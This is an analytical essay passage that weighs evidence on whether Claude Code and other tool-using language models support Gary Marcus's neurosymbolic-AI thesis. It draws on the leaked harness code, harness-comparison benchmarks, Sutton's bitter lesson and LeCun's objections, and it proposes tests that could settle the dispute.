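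His second piece of evidence is Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which reads a software project, edits its files and runs commands. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that Anthropic accidentally published the agent's source code in March 2026, about 500,000 lines in roughly 1,900 files. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, Marcus picked out one file, print.ts, which has 3,167 lines and 486 branch points nested up to 12 levels deep. He called it the kernel of Claude Code and compared it to the classical AI of John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky. In his account, Anthropic needed to get certain patterns exactly right and could not trust a network to do so. He concluded that Claude Code is better because it is neurosymbolic, not because of scaling.

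The file is weak evidence for that conclusion. *What Claude Code's Leak Revealed About AI Engineering* reports that it includes a run loop for the agent, but also code that handles interruptions, limits the rate of requests, logs in to Amazon's cloud service and loads plugins. Any large program needs code like that. *Claude Code Exposed* (2026) places the loop that alternates between the model and its tools in a different file, the 1,729-line query.ts.

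The size of the code is also weak evidence for the hybrid thesis. In a post on X, Marcus counted 53 symbolic tools and 500,000 lines of symbolic code. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) cites a study that classed only about 1.6% of the code as AI decision logic and the rest as harness, such as safety controls and context management. Line counts leave out the model's weights, which contain nearly all of Claude's knowledge of programming. Software can also consist entirely of explicit rules without being considered intelligent, as an email program does.

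### Two more careful arguments for hybrids

Belle and Marcus make a case that does not depend on the leak. Changing the names in a valid argument leaves it valid, but language models often make mistakes when names change. Belle and Marcus infer that a solver separate from the model is unavoidable.

Some of their evidence is out of date. They cite a 2022 planning study by Kambhampati's group, but Gemini 3.1 Pro now solves only about 6% fewer planning tasks when the terms in them are renamed. The weakness has not quite gone, but it now gives their argument less support.

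Belle and Marcus don't think adding a tool is enough. The model must still be able to use the tool and to turn a word problem into the right calculation, which takes common sense. Marcus and Lenat ran into this problem in 2023 when they asked GPT-3 to translate a question about touching a blue object on a certain date into Cyc's logical language. The translation looked right at first, but it had the date touching the object.

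d'Avila Garcez draws a stricter line. Every neural network runs on a computer that follows explicit rules, and he says that writing a network in Python does not make it neurosymbolic. By the same reasoning, the login and plugin code around Claude doesn't count. The code that Claude writes and runs does count, but in his terms it makes Claude Code only a hybrid system.

He wants integration to be a cycle in which developers extract rules from a partly trained network, reason formally about them, and train the corrected rules back into a more compact network before the next round of learning. Running Claude Code doesn't change Claude's weights, so it isn't evidence that this cycle works. He counts Claude Code as neurosymbolic AI, but he also worries that agents like it execute code without a formal account of what the code means, which he thinks is a problem neurosymbolic AI should solve.

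### The bitter lesson, LeCun's objection and the calculator

In his 2019 essay "The bitter lesson", Richard Sutton argued that AI researchers since the 1950s had repeatedly tried to build human insights into their machines, and that systems relying on search, learning and large amounts of computation kept overtaking them. For example, chess programs with strategies devised by people lost to programs that learned from data. Sutton told Scientific American in 2025 that the lesson still applies, so he expects a hand-crafted symbolic part to be a mistake.

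In "The Bitter Lesson", Sutton objects to hand-built knowledge, not to every program that follows explicit rules. Search is one of the two methods he recommends, and a search through chess moves is a symbolic program. A Python interpreter doesn't contain instructions for solving a particular problem, so a model that learns when to call one does not go against the lesson. Hundreds of handwritten branches that told a model how to fix a bug would go against it. Critics of the essay reply that Sutton underrates the symbolic half of systems such as Stockfish.

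LeCun's objection that neurosymbolic methods are incompatible with neural-network learning has a technical basis. As a solver's input gradually changes, its answer stays the same and then suddenly flips, which leaves no slope for gradient descent to follow. Editing a program causes the same problem. Logic tensor networks avoid it by using degrees of truth. The problem is serious for the design version of the hybrid thesis, but it matters much less when a model calls Python, because reinforcement learning can reward the finished attempt without needing a slope through the interpreter.

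The most common reply to Marcus is that people use programs too. Using a calculator doesn't change an accountant's brain, and it isn't evidence of how that brain is organised. In the forum thread *o3 and Grok 4 accidentally vindicate neurosymbolic AI*, one commenter added that if a Python interpreter is enough to make a system neurosymbolic, the big AI companies have been winning for Marcus's side since 2022.

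This reply works against the design version but not the tool version, which is a claim about the whole system. Accountants need calculators to be fast and accurate, and neural networks might have turned out not to need them. Marcus has written that he sees the laboratories' use of harnesses as vindication, not as a failure on their part. The roboticist Leslie Kaelbling regards the argument over who is right as a distraction and uses whatever makes her robots better.

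### Questions that make the dispute testable

If the two camps agree that Claude Code consists of a network and a lot of ordinary software, and disagree only on what to call it, they have no substantive disagreement. Four questions about any symbolic part would give them something substantive to disagree about.

- Who wrote it? If people had to design it for the task, that supports the design version. If the model wrote it, or if it is a general program like Python, it supports at most the tool version.
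- Does the model choose to call it? A part that runs on a fixed schedule makes up for something the model doesn't do, while a part that the model calls when it sees fit belongs with the accountant's calculator.
- Does performance fall when someone removes it? If not, the part was unnecessary, however many lines it has.
- Does the loss shrink with stronger models? The absorption view predicts that it will, and the hybrid thesis predicts that some of it will remain.

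It is unclear how much of Claude Code's harness was written by people. Anthropic's engineers were responsible for it, but the company had claimed that its AI wrote a growing share of its code, eventually 100%. *What Claude Code's Leak Revealed About AI Engineering* notes that Anthropic never defined what it was measuring. If the claim is even roughly true, a neural network wrote much of the symbolic code that Marcus admires.

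The model makes most of the choices about which tools to use. *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026) compared OpenAI's Codex CLI and the open-source OpenCode with a much smaller research prototype. All three run a simple loop in which the model chooses the next tool at every turn. Other parts of a harness restrict the model regardless of what it chooses, but they don't do its reasoning. According to *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven systems, Claude Code's definitions of its helper agents can include lists of permitted tools, turn limits and permission rules.

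Anthropic has been moving more decisions to the model. Its *Agent Harness Design* describes letting Claude write a short program that calls several tools and passes on only the useful output. On BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 45.3% when it couldn't filter its tools' output and 61.6% when it could. This gain is good evidence for the tool version, since it came from running exact code, but weak evidence for the design version, because the model wrote the code.

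### What a coding harness adds

Researchers test what a harness contributes by keeping the model fixed and changing the harness. METR, which measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete, compared Claude Code and Codex with its own default harnesses. METR (2026) found that neither seemed to outperform the defaults, at least for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. One of those defaults simply lets the model act, see the result and repeat.

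Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in three harnesses: Claude Code, OpenCode and the minimal mini-SWE-agent. Their main benchmark was SWE-bench Verified, which asks agents to fix real software bugs. An agent solves somewhat different tasks each time it runs, so they also reran each combination unchanged. Swapping the harness changed about as many outcomes as rerunning the same one. Where the data could limit the difference between two harnesses, it was at most 2 to 5 points. The exceptions went in both directions, as OpenCode trailed by 8 to 9 points with one model and led by 14 with another.

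The gain also seems to shrink as models improve. *Beyond the Model* (2026) measured how far two more elaborate harnesses beat mini-SWE-agent on SWE-bench Verified. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenHands led by 13.6 points and SWE-agent by 9.6. With Claude 4 Sonnet, the leads were 5.5 and 4.1. A similar gap narrowed from Qwen3-Max to Qwen3.7-Max on a harder benchmark, though the decline was not smooth in every family of models. Some of the decline may occur because stronger models leave fewer unsolved tasks that a better harness could help with.

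*Harness-Zero* (2026) replaces the harness's code with a second copy of the model, which reviews each step before it runs. Compared with a code harness, this scored 4 points higher with DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 1 point higher with GPT-5.6 Sol, but 1 point lower with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 12 points lower with the smallest model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Qwen replaced 66% of the steps it reviewed and did more harm than good. A strong enough network can therefore take over some of the harness's work, though the review made each attempt take about 2.4 times as long as with mini-SWE-agent.

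Anthropic's engineers have had the same experience, reporting that their early harnesses raised Claude's performance well above the baseline but later stopped helping. According to *Harness Design Moves, Not Shrinks*, a commentary on that post, the engineers treat each component as an assumption about what the model can't do alone. With Opus 4.6, they dropped the component that divided a project into short stages. But the commentary's title suggests that developers find new uses for a harness as the old ones disappear.

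*Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) found that a harness can still matter a lot. One version of the harness kept the whole conversation in order. The other used fixed rules to shorten old tool results as the context window filled up, and to step in when the agent stalled or repeated itself. The second version did better on all three benchmarks when the context window was small, but the two had similar scores on two of them when it was large. So the rules mostly made up for limited context. The gap between harnesses for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 had a similar cause, so a large harness effect is not necessarily a symbolic one.

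These studies count against Marcus's explanation of why Claude Code is good. If its 500,000 lines of code were the reason, the same models should do much worse in a harness a fraction of the size, but they usually don't. The studies provide almost no evidence against the version of the hybrid thesis that credits tools, because every harness in them still runs the code that the model writes. The AlphaProof Nexus comparison had the same limitation, since all of its agents used Lean.

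### How both positions have moved

Critics accuse Marcus of replacing a strong claim with a weak one, while he accuses the neural-network camp of adopting his ideas without admitting it. The table lists dated statements from both sides. The remarks by Geoffrey Hinton, a neural-network pioneer, come from Marcus's 2025 essay, so they were selected by Marcus, his opponent.

| Year | Who | Position |
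|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Marcus | Operations on variables, structured representations and records of individuals are all indispensable |
| 2015 | Hinton | Belief in classical AI's symbols is as mistaken as belief that light travels through an ether |
| 2018 | Marcus | Networks should do the perceiving, and symbolic systems the inference and abstraction |
| 2018 | Hinton | Hybrids are like adding electricity to a petrol engine instead of building an electric car |
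| 2019 | Sutton | Search and learning with more computation beat built-in human insight |
| 2020 | Hinton | Deep learning will be able to do everything |
| 2024 | Marcus | Generative AI will soon flame out, and the future is neurosymbolic |
| 2025 | Marcus | o3 and Grok 4 vindicate neurosymbolic AI |
| 2025 | Sutton | A hand-crafted symbolic element is probably a mistake |
| 2026 | Marcus | Claude Code is the biggest advance since the language model, because it is neurosymbolic |

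Marcus has consistently asked for both neural and symbolic components. The charge that he once wanted to abandon deep learning is false; in 2018 he called it one tool among many. Claude Code is a hybrid, but its division of labour is close to the reverse of the one he proposed that year. His proposal gave inference and abstraction to the symbolic system. In Claude Code the network does the inference, reading the bug report, working out the cause and writing the repair, while the symbolic parts run the code and keep the records.

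Marcus's standard for success has also loosened. In the 2025 essay he wrote that general AI would need far more integration than adding an interpreter to a language model, and that keeping such models at the core might be a mistake. Nine months later he said that Anthropic had gone exactly where he had been pointing for 25 years, although Claude Code has a language model at its core. In *AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry, ChatGPT, and why the future of AI is neurosymbolic*, Marcus (2024) named ChatGPT as the leading example of an approach that would flame out, but OpenAI had added a code interpreter to it in 2023, so it was already neurosymbolic by his later definition.

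Deep-learning advocates have moved at least as far. Hinton's forecast that deep learning would do everything left no obvious role for a Python interpreter, and in 2018 he credited all recent progress to data and none to putting programs inside. Companies built on neural networks now advertise what their models can do with programs. Hinton made no exception for programs that sit outside a network that learns to use them, though defenders can draw that distinction. LeCun called Marcus's 2018 paper mostly wrong and later agreed that pure language models are not an adequate route to general AI, but he has not endorsed hybrids as the alternative.

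### What each side would have to see

A fair test of the tool version would use exact problems longer than any in the model's training, with unfamiliar names. The tool version would fail if the model did as well on them without tools, at an acceptable cost. Its defenders would also have to say in advance what counts as a tool. In a 2025 essay, Marcus says reasoning models borrow search and repeated attempts from symbolic AI, and d'Avila Garcez calls extra computation at answering time a step towards neurosymbolic AI. If a chain of thought counts as symbolic machinery, no success by a reasoning model could refute the thesis, and Chollet's reading of o3 has the same problem.

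Supporters of the absorption view would have to give it up if the performance gap between models with and without code execution stayed about the same over several generations. Companies continuing to offer tools would not refute the view, because programs calculate with so little compute that calling one would make sense even for a flawless model.

Sutton's position would be harder to defend if a system with a designed-in symbolic part kept its lead as general models grew. Marcus's best candidate is a hybrid with a symbolic planner, which he describes in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*. Timothy Duggan, Pierrick Lorang, Hong Lu and Matthias Scheutz tested it on a robot version of the Tower of Hanoi. With three blocks, the hybrid succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 34% for the better of two purely neural robot models. With four blocks, which it had not seen before,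 the hybrid succeeded 78% of the time and both neural models failed. The hybrid also used nearly a hundred times less energy. Marcus concedes that it was purpose-built and that he would prefer a general system that works out what each task requires. The experiment is a single comparison, and repeating it with each new generation of robot models would show whether the gap closes.

LeCun's objection would fail if a network and an exact solver trained together, at the scale of today's leading models, outperformed a network trained alone.

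Marcus has also made a forecast that could fail even if the hybrid thesis is right. In an interview summarised in Antithesis' *Gary Marcus in conversation with Will Wilson*, he said that general AI also needs better models of the world, better reasoning about time and space, and the ability to find structure in raw data, and that this would take at least a decade. If a language model reached general AI within a few years because it could run Python, that would confirm the tool version of the thesis and refute his forecast.
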